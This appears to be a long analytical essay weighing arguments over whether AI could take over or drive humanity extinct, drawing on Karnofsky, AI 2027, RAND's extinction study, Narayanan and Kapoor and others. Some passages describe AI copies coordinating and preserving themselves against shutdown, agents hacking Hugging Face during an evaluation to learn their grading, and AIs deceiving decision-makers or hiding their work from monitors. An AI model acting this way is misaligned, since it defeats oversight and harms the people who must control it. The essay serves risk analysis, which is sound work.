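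The objection that AI would be too weak hardly applies here, because the AI never has to overpower anyone. But the most direct result is disempowerment rather than extinction. In the milder version, people are rich but have no say. In the harsher one, AI-run industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in extinction. They don't support that last step well enough. High prices alone would not starve people who grow their own food on their own land, so someone or something would also have to take the land.

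Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society in this account slides toward disaster without serious opposition. It includes feedback that worsens the trend but omits feedback that would slow it. People also act on what they expect, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of powerful AI could therefore set off major conflict well before the AI arrives.

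Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. This is a good answer for a single firm, but a weaker one for a law that binds all firms or a treaty that binds rival states. Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the handover to AI would be smooth, though conflict could also speed it up if governments turned to AI to win.

### Would the copies act together?

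Unlike the argument for gradual disempowerment, Karnofsky's argument depends on the AIs acting together. He assumes this, asking what would happen if AI systems did coordinate to overthrow humanity. Without coordination, the 300 million copies would not be a single force, and many might help people against the rest.

There are reasons to expect the AIs to coordinate. Copies of one system start with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so each can predict the others well. There might also be only a few different systems. If up to five companies each ran one to three leading models, many millions of copies would come from about ten models, and ten parties can bargain more easily than millions. In the scenario *AI 2027*, single copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself, the way a company does while its employees come and go.

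But similar minds don't necessarily have common interests. Copies would cooperate reliably if they all wanted the same state of the world, but not if each wanted power for itself, just as two equally selfish people might fight over the last loaf of bread. Copies might also become less alike as companies adapted them to different jobs or let them keep learning. AIs from rival companies would find it harder to cooperate, since each would need some assurance that the other would keep its word. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the two AIs solve this by building a joint successor to replace them both, but admit that checking the successor would be tricky.

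A large conspiracy also has many possible informers. If 300 million copies each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plan, we would expect about 300 to reveal it. But identical copies do not decide independently. If one keeps silent, most others in a similar position probably will too, though a flaw that makes one talk could make thousands talk. Coordination among copies of one model is plausible enough to take seriously. Coordination among models from competing companies and countries, which Karnofsky's largest numbers include, is much more doubtful.

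### Would they keep their hardware?

The largest AI populations need the largest data centers, and there are few of these. Epoch AI estimates that a major Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The top sites are growing quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027.

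Closing the leading developers' data centers would leave a lot of hardware elsewhere. OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Escaped copies could try to rent or hijack some of the rest.

The 7 million digital workers of 2025 ran on the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or roughly 15 workers per chip. At that rate, a secret site with 1,000 H100s could run about 15,000 workers, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows for anywhere from 800 to 600,000. Even 15,000 skilled workers could do a lot of harm, but that is closer to the staff of a large research institute than to the population of a country. To run hundreds of millions of copies, the AIs would need large, visible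 sites, and either people's permission to use them or the means to defend them.

### Would there be work for all of them?

The argument also assumes that companies and governments would quickly find uses for so many new workers. A trading firm that suddenly gained a million staff would have to decide what they should do, who reports to whom and how to stop them from getting in each other's way. New products also need prototypes, trials, regulatory approval and customers, and a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop. If the first developer's lead lasted between six months and two years, many of the AI copies might have little useful to do in that time.

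Some of this friction would be temporary, because copies could manage other copies and companies will have had years of practice with less capable systems. AI research is easier to expand because most of it happens on computers, but adding workers still helps only up to a point. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies that each think 50 times faster than a person do as much thinking as 15 million researchers. But they speed up progress in AI algorithms only about 50-fold, because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

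A takeover might not need hundreds of millions of copies, however, if a few million were in the right places. Rivalry between states could put them there. Governments that saw human-level AI as a decisive military advantage would probably use it first for weapons, surveillance and control of resources. They might also move its development to guarded sites with their own power supply, built to withstand spies and missiles. Such sites would give the AI much of what it would need for the headquarters Karnofsky describes.

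## The view that a capable system would still be too weak

Both arguments for the risk treat thinking as the main limit on what an AI could do. Critics reply that thinking alone has no physical effect, whether it comes from one superintelligence or from 300 million copies of a good engineer. Over ten years, a programmer, a journalist, two computer scientists, a hardware entrepreneur and a physicist have each made a version of this argument. Most accept that machines may come to think better than people do. They give five main reasons for doubting that this would be enough: an AI has no body, it cannot test its hypotheses unaided, physical work is slow and full of details that planners do not foresee, AI depends on people to keep it running, and people would resist.

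### A mind without hands

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asks how Stephen Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Because Hawking was paralyzed, he could have known everything about cat behavior and still failed. An AI on a server would start out in the same position, because it would have to talk to people to get anything done. Cegłowski then replaces Hawking with Einstein, who could use his arms. Einstein would have to resort to force, which cats are good at resisting, so even an AI with a body might struggle to make people comply. Numbers and equipment don't guarantee success either. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were troubling its farmers, but the emus won by scattering and avoiding pitched battles.

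The examples of Hawking's cat and the emus show that intelligence does not by itself move things that resist, but they are less useful as forecasts. Hawking could have asked an assistant to pick up the cat, and European settlers wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island in the early nineteenth century without help from the army. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that the abilities that make people better than mice at building submarines and particle accelerators must have evolved to solve very different problems. Abilities that general should also help with strategy and invention, and so with winning conflicts. This explains how the more intelligent side gets tools such as nets and sedatives, but not how a program that starts with only a server would get them.

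In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), an essay for his newsletter Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. His example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realized in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, tens of thousands of people spent years on the work, and President Truman decided how to use the bombs. An AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need help to build it, and would then have to keep control of it, which Szilard could not do.

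### Experiments, boats and bicycle tires

Cegłowski also doubts that an AI could learn quickly. Observing the real world takes seconds or longer, however fast the observer thinks, and the first AI would have only humans to learn from. He suggests that we might have to look after it for decades before it could enslave us. Part of this now looks wrong, since today's models learn from stored human writing in months rather than decades. But testing a hypothesis about a new material or organism still requires making it and observing what it does. Lee makes this point about the self-replicating nanomachines in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios. A major scientific review in 2006 found that nobody could reliably predict whether such machines were feasible, and Lee knew of no meaningful progress since. People do make nanoscale devices in the form of computer chips, but the plants that produce them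 cost billions of dollars each.

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, George Hotz (2026) argues that human slowness is generally not what holds up hardware work. The boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make with people barely involved. Hotz has shipped a device about as complex as a cell phone, and he describes suppliers sending the wrong part, something failing at random after 20 minutes, and a chip warping in the soldering oven. He thinks all these problems are manageable. He criticizes AI 2040, a scenario that includes a data center in the ocean, and asks whether its writers considered barnacles. He suspects that they would struggle to change a bicycle tire even with help from a superintelligent ChatGPT.

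A little arithmetic shows how much such waiting matters. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes to waiting for physical processes, and suppose that the thinking becomes s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

If s is 50, the speed of the AI researchers in *AI 2027*, a project that spends half its time waiting goes only about twice as fast, and one that spends a tenth of its time waiting goes about eight and a half times as fast.

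Hotz's three-month delay doesn't limit a chip factory's output, however, because the factory starts new batches while earlier ones are still in progress. A designer who must learn from one generation before starting the next can do so only about four times a year. The delay would therefore seriously slow an AI that needed a dozen successive redesigns of something new, but would hardly slow one that wanted more of an existing product.

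### Dependence and resistance

Lee argues that even an AI that could design a virus deadly enough to kill everyone would have a reason not to release it, because it would still need people to keep its data centers running. Large staffs constantly repair the power grid and the internet, and if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop. In 2023 few if any robots could fix an overhead power line or replace a failing server, and the robots also needed people to repair them. Lee later debated this point with Ajeya Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used.

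Depending on human workers gives an AI a motive to keep people alive, but it would not stop an AI that miscalculated or did not care what happened to it afterwards. It also does not protect people from disempowerment, since an AI that needs workers could keep them working.

Lee expects an AI to have trouble recruiting people, because people trust old friends over strangers and are more easily persuaded in person than by email. An AI might trick some gullible people out of money or secrets, but a takeover would need co-conspirators who work on a project for months or years and hide it from their families. Lee finds it hard to imagine how an AI could inspire that loyalty in many people. Kaveh adds that a synchronized worldwide attack would have to go unnoticed throughout its preparation, which he thinks is logistically impossible.

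An AI might try to do without human helpers by hacking physical facilities. Lee asked Matthew Mittelsteadt, a cybersecurity expert, for the most important hacks of this kind in the previous 15 years, and Mittelsteadt named three. A computer worm slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium, hackers cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and a ransomware attack closed an American fuel pipeline for a few days. Lee says that such attacks would still be only a nuisance if they became 100 times as common and ten times as damaging. That would mean about 20 attacks a year, with perhaps two million people losing power in a single blackout, which is worse than a nuisance but nowhere near extinction.

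The five claims support one another less than they seem to, because human help would weaken several of them at once. People can do physical work for an AI, run its experiments and deal with wrong parts, so much of the objection rests on Lee's doubts about co-conspirators. But in *AI 2027*, the workers who build the factories think they are doing a well-paid job, not joining a conspiracy. Lee himself finds it conceivable that an AI could trick someone into making a virus in an existing laboratory.

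### Never, not soon or not today

People who make these claims have different periods in mind, and their titles can be bolder than their arguments.

| Claim | Who makes it | Never, not soon or not today? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI has no body | Cegłowski, Lee | Cegłowski: not today, since he says only that AI would "initially" lack a body. Lee: not soon, but robots may do much of the physical work in a few decades |
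| It cannot test hypotheses unaided | Cegłowski, Lee | Not soon. Cegłowski speaks of decades, and Lee does not know whether nanomachines are possible at all |
| Physical work is slow and full of unforeseen details | Hotz, Kaveh | Hotz: not soon. Kaveh: not this decade or in the foreseeable future |
| AI depends on people | Lee | Not soon, for the same reason as with bodies |
| People would resist | Cegłowski, Lee, Kaveh | Cegłowski sets no date. Lee: for as long as people control physical assets. Kaveh: not in the foreseeable future |

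None of these writers claims that AI could never cause human extinction. Kaveh comes closest, with a title that ends in "and Probably Ever", but argues only that extinction within the decade or the foreseeable future is highly unrealistic. Hotz denies that a sudden takeover will happen, but he thinks that machines, or some hybrid of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long term. Cegłowski grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He says we don't know how to answer the empirical question of how far above us the limit lies.

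### Capability and power in *AI as Normal Technology*

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason to expect AI to stay weak. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world slowly and under human direction. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because new methods have to become products, people have to start using those products, and firms and laws have to adapt. Each of these stages limits how fast AI can change the world.

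Narayanan and Kapoor's case about safety depends on separating capability from power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, and rises as the tools improve. For example, we can forecast elections better than our ancestors on the savanna could because we have polls, training and software, and biology has little to do with it. If they are right, there is no fixed level of human ability for AI to surpass, and they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objects that evolution had no reason to perfect human forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that teams of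 experts with the right tools can already get almost all the accuracy that the available data allow.

Many of the limits on a capable system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI that became twice as good at medicine by rewriting its own code would not gain a license to prescribe. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people decide, at many points, how much power a capable system gets. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that power follows from capability, which leaves them little to work on except the system's goals.

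Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to control AI by methods that work whatever its goals are. Developers and users can audit and monitor a system, build in fail-safes and circuit breakers that cut it off when something goes wrong, and apply the principle of least privilege, which gives it only the permissions its task requires. They also want society to become more resilient, so that it can better withstand harm and recover from it.

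In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They note that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. Keeping AI scarce would take increasingly intrusive controls over what people may publish and build, and one breakthrough that made training cheap could undo them all. Defenders would do better to guard the later steps of an attack. Someone who wants a biological weapon has to obtain materials and equipment and master tacit knowledge (practical know-how that nobody has written down), so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies.

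The same essay concedes that the slow spread of AI through the economy is no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for a company to reorganize before they do harm. The argument about speed limits therefore has little bearing on a hostile AI, and the argument about safety has to hold without it. Competition could weaken the safety argument too. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, mentions the profit motive and the AI race between the United States and China as forces that could hurry AI past the obstacles in its way.

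In 2026 the external limits turned out to be weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as hacking. They had also paid too little attention to what can go wrong before release, having written a year earlier that risks arise when AI is deployed rather than when it is developed. They wrote then that control did not even seem particularly hard, but now describe it as an unsolved problem that needs more research, better tools and changes inside the companies.

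They think that much of their view has held up. They fairly point out that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that the agents gave themselves away while they were still far from causing serious harm. But the agents used their hacking skill to gain access that nobody meant to give them, so in this case capability did lead to a little power. The 2025 guide says that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external. Much of the argument depends on the words in brackets, since limits that should exist offer no protection until somebody builds them.

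### How the scenarios describe the killing

Kaveh thinks that people who predict extinction are trying to prove the wrong thing. They try to prove that superintelligence is possible and could be misaligned, then assume that it would have thousands of reasons to kill nearly everyone and thousands of easy ways to do it. Their scenarios therefore contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh wants to know whether, how and why such machines would kill nearly everyone.

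Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, in which the killing of humans in 2030 makes room for factories and solar panels on the prairies and icecaps. This requires an enormous industry by then, and Kaveh objects that moving the material for a machine civilization around the globe takes a long time. He reads the scenario as assuming that a superintelligence could duplicate the world's supply chains overnight.

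A lack of detail about a step in a scenario does not prove that the step is difficult. Bostrom would say that the details are unknowable, and a writer who knew a workable method would have good reason not to publish it. The complaint is still a good one, because a claim of extinction depends on the steps that get the least attention. Explaining how a system came to have the wrong goals does not show that it could reach the last survivors. The missing detail matters much less for permanent disempowerment. In *AI 2027*, people lose control without a single attack before anyone dies. Kaveh's point about hauling material is a strong objection to extinction in 2030 but a weak one to extinction in 2060.

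### From present weakness to lasting weakness

Many people move from what AI cannot do now to what it will never do. Written out, the inference is:

1. Today's AI could not kill everyone or take permanent control.
2. Some limit prevents it.
3. The same limit will hold for every more capable system that people build.
4. Therefore, no such system could do it.

The third step is sound if physics or logistics sets the limit. Better reasoning won't make a ship from China go faster, and an experiment on a growing organism has to wait for the organism to grow. The step fails if the limit comes from current models, which their makers keep replacing, or from the access those models have. Access can change overnight if an operator connects a system to a laboratory or a bank account, even if the system stays the same.

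By this test, the five claims differ widely. The lack of a body is mostly a limit of access, since robots exist and an AI could control them if someone connected it or if it broke in. Experiments involve both kinds of limit, because someone has to grant the use of a laboratory and the experiment still takes time to run. Slow physical work is the limit most likely to last. An AI would depend on people because of how the present economy works, which is hard to change quickly but which companies are paying to change. Resistance depends on what people choose to do, so it isn't guaranteed.

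Limits in the models themselves have tended not to last. In 2016 Cegłowski wrote that a neural network could not be improved by repeated tweaking, short of retraining it on more data. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites the evaluator METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the current acceleration. He also recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI reached it in July 2025.

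Narayanan and Kapoor observe that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology up to 2026 proved "eerily accurate", but that his predictions about its effects on society were wrong even in their overall direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This supports the distinction between capability and power, but it is one forecaster's record over five years, and most of the systems in that period were much weaker than those of 2026.

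Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he says their best arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change AI will bring, not its direction. In his view, they show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, that it will be more uneven and less powerful, and that society will change more gradually. He knows of no conclusive sceptical argument, so a responsible sceptic has to allow that the other side may be right.

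Hotz's boats and chips fit this description well, and so does Lee's account of the robots. They show that a takeover would take time. That makes us safe only if people would use the time. Lee makes this assumption explicit, writing that a takeover would be "a gradual, multi-decade process" and that we would have plenty of time to change course. Gradual disempowerment challenges that assumption because it is also slow, and each step looks sensible to the people who take it. A takeover that began in 2023 and lasted a few decades would also end before 2070, the last year that Carlsmith's estimate covers.

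Lee wants people to isolate the computers that run power plants and pipelines from the internet, keep human operators in charge of military drones, and think hard before filling the economy with robots and self-driving cars. He calls this approach "physicalism". On this view, AI will stay weak only if people avoid giving it control of physical systems.

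## Whether any available means could kill everyone

Kaveh complained that people who predict extinction say almost nothing about how everyone would be killed. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, three researchers at RAND, tried to work this out in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. A scenario counted only if it left nobody alive, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was not enough.

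In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American, Vermeer (2025) reports that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tools it might have. They then tried to disprove this by working through how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people commonly regard as existential threats.

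One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis like this, but showing that all three routes fail wouldn't confirm it, because a fourth might still work.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The RAND team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give it a part in the decision, it could deceive the decision-makers, or it could gain control without permission. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the team's conclusion that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to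 cause extinction."

This finding depends partly on how much a nuclear war would cool the planet, which scientists dispute, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, whereas Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and milder effects. But even the higher estimate leaves billions of people alive, so RAND's answer would change only if both sides had greatly underestimated the harm.

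Vermeer considers an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an AI would have to reach them too. In the full report, which is more cautious than his article, the team could not determine whether an engineered pandemic is a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Other researchers have not settled the question either. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) call the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century.

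Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move to wherever remained habitable, even the poles. Deliberate warming on a far greater scale might, because even isolated groups could not survive if no part of the planet remained habitable. The RAND report calls this route "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team found it unclear what AI would contribute. An AI would have to direct large-scale industrial production and hide that production's purpose and effects from international monitors. A system that could do this for long would already have much of the power that a takeover is supposed to gain.

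The starting hypothesis therefore did worse than suggested by the article's subtitle, which says "a little math" shows it wouldn't be that easy. People's numbers and dispersal don't make it impossible to kill them all. The hypothesis survives only as a claim about difficulty. According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and each would be immensely hard to carry out. He concludes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

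### How many survivors would be enough

If a disaster killed 99.99% of 8 billion people, 800,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99995% of humanity.

In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez estimated how likely it is that the survivors of a collapse of civilization would die out within about a generation. Her cases do not involve an AI.

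| Share killed | Survivors out of 8 billion | Rodriguez's judgment of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Very unlikely, even with a nuclear winter |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely, even with badly damaged infrastructure and a temporary change of climate |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | Less likely than not |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | More likely than not |

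Rodriguez is less optimistic about small numbers of survivors than Vermeer sounds. She thinks a few thousand people could recover but probably wouldn't. They would exceed her estimate of the minimum viable population, the 100 to 1,000 people needed for enough genetic diversity. The greater danger is that they fail to grow food or that a run of droughts and storms kills them.

If 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, a band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Rodriguez expects existing supplies to last them for a decade or more while they learn to farm and fish. But more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia, because they did not know how to hunt there. Rodriguez answers that survivors would have books and modern tools, and that between one and two billion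 people today are subsistence farmers. She calls the analysis a first step and spent about an hour on some of the questions in the 99.99% case, so the table is more useful as a guide to rough scale than as a forecast.

For a disease, f is the share of people it reaches multiplied by the share of those people it kills. If it reached 99.9% of humanity and killed 99.99% of the people it reached, nearly 9 million would survive, about 8 million of them because isolation kept the disease from reaching them. Making the disease deadlier would not kill those 8 million, so RAND's pandemic scenario depends on what the AI could do after the first wave of deaths.

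The RAND team adds that a capable adversary might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. But a community remote enough to escape one disaster would have a better than average chance of escaping another. Two disasters that each killed 99.9% of people would therefore probably leave more than the 8,000 survivors expected if their effects were independent.

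Dispersal also protects people because extinction requires every group to die out. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez uses this kind of calculation to show how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction, and she warns that it understates the risk if the groups' fates are linked.

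An AI that hunted survivors would link them. Let q be the probability that it can find and kill every group. The chance of extinction is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.99^800.

If q is 10%, the result is just over 10%, and doubling the number of groups barely changes it. Scattered communities are therefore well protected against a drought or an epidemic, but much less protected against an intelligent pursuer that is still working. It is doubtful that the pursuer would still be working, because the RAND team thinks the infrastructure AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

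### Methods that nobody has described

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argues that Vermeer and colleagues give no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three routes that people already know. It objects that they tried to predict what something vastly more intelligent would do by listing what they could think of themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares would make the same objection with their chess analogy.

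Some readers of the Observatory's essay were not persuaded. One asked for a concrete example. Another agreed that people cannot reason like a superhuman system, but thought that even such a system would have a limited set of tools. This reader also thought that anyone who rejects RAND's list should first name a strategy missing from it.

New means of destruction do appear. Nobody in 1900 could have listed nuclear weapons, because nobody knew about fission. But according to RAND's analysis, even nuclear weapons, the most destructive of the following century, could not kill everyone. Predictions that rely on technology nobody has built have failed. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He adds, fairly, that someone can be a serial doom-monger and still be right.

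Nobody has publicly described a workable method outside RAND's list, but how much that lowers the chance that one exists depends on how likely human researchers would be to miss it. Suppose the chance starts at 50%. If researchers would miss such a method nine times out of ten, their failure to find one lowers the chance only to about 47%. If they would miss it one time in five, the chance falls to about 17%. The Observatory is right that the first case is closer to the truth when the method would take superhuman intelligence to discover. But the 50% is only an assumption. An argument for near-certain extinction needs a high probability that an unknown method exists, and the mere possibility of one doesn't establish that.

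Even a method that nobody has thought of would have to affect every inhabited place at once, or leave behind something that could find the people it missed. This requirement doesn't rule out such a method, but it makes asking for an example more reasonable than asking for the winning moves in a chess game. Someone could explain in general terms how the last communities would die without giving anyone instructions, but public warnings rarely do. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for example, lists new weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the centralization of power as routes that experts fear, but it doesn't explain what would happen to the survivors.

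### Control first, extinction later

The Observatory also argues that an AI could cause extinction without an unknown weapon if it took control first. Those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might likewise take control by showing enough strength, or by persuading and paying people. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

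The Dutch example makes control look too easy to gain. Germany had already invaded with a large army, and the bombing only ended a campaign that the Dutch were losing. An AI without an army could not expect the same result from the same number of deaths. The occupation also lasted only five years.

The general point is much stronger than the example. Isolated communities are an obstacle mainly to an attacker that has to act before people can respond or the power fails. An AI in secure control of the world's industry and armed forces could spend decades looking for the last of them. One reader accused the Observatory of changing the question, because RAND had deliberately confined itself to techniques that could cause extinction. This is a fair defense of the study's scope, but it doesn't address the claim that a takeover would make those techniques much easier to use.

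Some researchers go further and treat loss of control as nearly equivalent to extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that an AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of its own goals "likely results in human extinction." At that point, extinction would depend on the AI's goals more than its means. An AI that wanted everyone dead could presumably kill them once its control was secure and it no longer needed human workers, but one that wanted only power might leave people alone unless they were in its way.

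Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding extinction during a fixed period is different from avoiding it forever. If an AI in control had a 1% chance each year of deciding to wipe people out, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. But a steady yearly risk is a large assumption, because an AI with stable goals might decide once whether to wipe people out and never reconsider.

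### Four requirements

The RAND team used the three routes to derive four things an AI would need to kill everyone, and concluded that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of them. Vermeer still finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The table compares these requirements with those for permanent disempowerment.

| RAND's requirement for extinction | Would permanent disempowerment need it? | Question it raises |
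|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | No | None here, because we are assuming the motive |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, though people might hand it over | Could an AI get people and computers to act for it? |
| The ability to persuade people and stay hidden | Persuasion probably, secrecy not always | Would anyone notice the preparations and stop them? |
| The ability to continue without human support | Not if people kept working for it | Could AI and its machines maintain themselves? |

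RAND's result is therefore poor evidence that humanity would keep control of its future. The team did not study disempowerment, which could happen even if some people survived. A failed attempt at extinction could leave 800,000 people alive in a world where machines controlled the remaining industry and weapons. The study doesn't show that disempowerment is likely either. Someone who predicts it still has to explain how an AI would gain control and why people could never take it back.

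The requirement of an extinction objective may also be too strict. It suits RAND's three routes, but the AI in Bostrom's scenario could wipe people out without having that objective, by building over the planet. That AI would still need to control physical systems and have machines that could run without us, both on an enormous scale.

The RAND team says that in the pandemic scenario an AI would have to be capable of the design work, but it does not list knowledge as a separate item among the four. An AI could control a laboratory, have willing helpers and still fail because its design did not work. To get a new design right, it would have to test it or reason well enough to do without tests.

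## Whether an AI could learn what it needs without running its own experiments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how the human body ages by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and their contradictory results make more experiments necessary. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He also thinks that even people 1,000 times smarter than today's best physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

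The experiment bottleneck means that progress can't go faster than the physical tests it depends on, however fast anyone thinks. It matters most for scenarios in which an AI wins by developing a new technology, because that usually takes many rounds of trials, and each round can't start until the previous one ends. For example, thirty two-week rounds would take more than a year.

The obvious way for an AI to avoid slow experiments is to run simulations. Kelly replies that a simulation runs faster than the process it models only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does, and a simpler model has to be checked against experiments, which take time. But engineers seldom need to model every molecule. Although Kelly rules out instant discovery, he accepts that simulations help researchers pick the most promising paths, and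 he expects AI to speed up discovery significantly.

### How much faster thinking helps

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this argument. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse does not make the trip ten times faster, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. The earlier formula for projects held up by waiting applies here too. With p as the share of the work that becomes s times faster, it reads

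S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is 2/3 and s is 10, so S = 1/(1/3 + 1/15) = 2.5, and the trip takes 72 minutes. Even an infinitely fast car could not cut the trip below an hour, a third of the original time.

In research, p is the share of the time that goes to thinking. Kelly suspects that thinking is only a small part of science. If so, S stays close to 1 however large s becomes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the rest of the work can shrink too, because good thinking reduces the need for tests. To include this, suppose that better planning divides the time spent on experiments by r:

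S = 1 / ((1 − p)/r + p/s).

The table gives the result for a researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster.

| Share of time that experiments take now | Experiments take as long as before | They take half as long | They take a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times faster | 2.2 | 11 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 20 | 92 |

In the top row, thinking 1,000 times faster adds almost nothing by itself, and nearly all the gain comes from spending less time on experiments. So the dispute is about p, which varies by field, and about how much intelligence can reduce the time spent on experiments.

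### Getting by with fewer experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI could reduce the time it spends on experiments. A better thinker may notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, or may find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many cheap, unreliable tests in parallel, or combine several tests in one and separate the results afterwards. It can also build equipment that does the experiments faster. Sometimes it can skip the test by designing something that works whichever hypothesis is true.

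One example is the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that a bottleneck can shrink a great deal once clever people work on it. But this progress came after 11 years of work, and the whole project took 13 years instead of 15.

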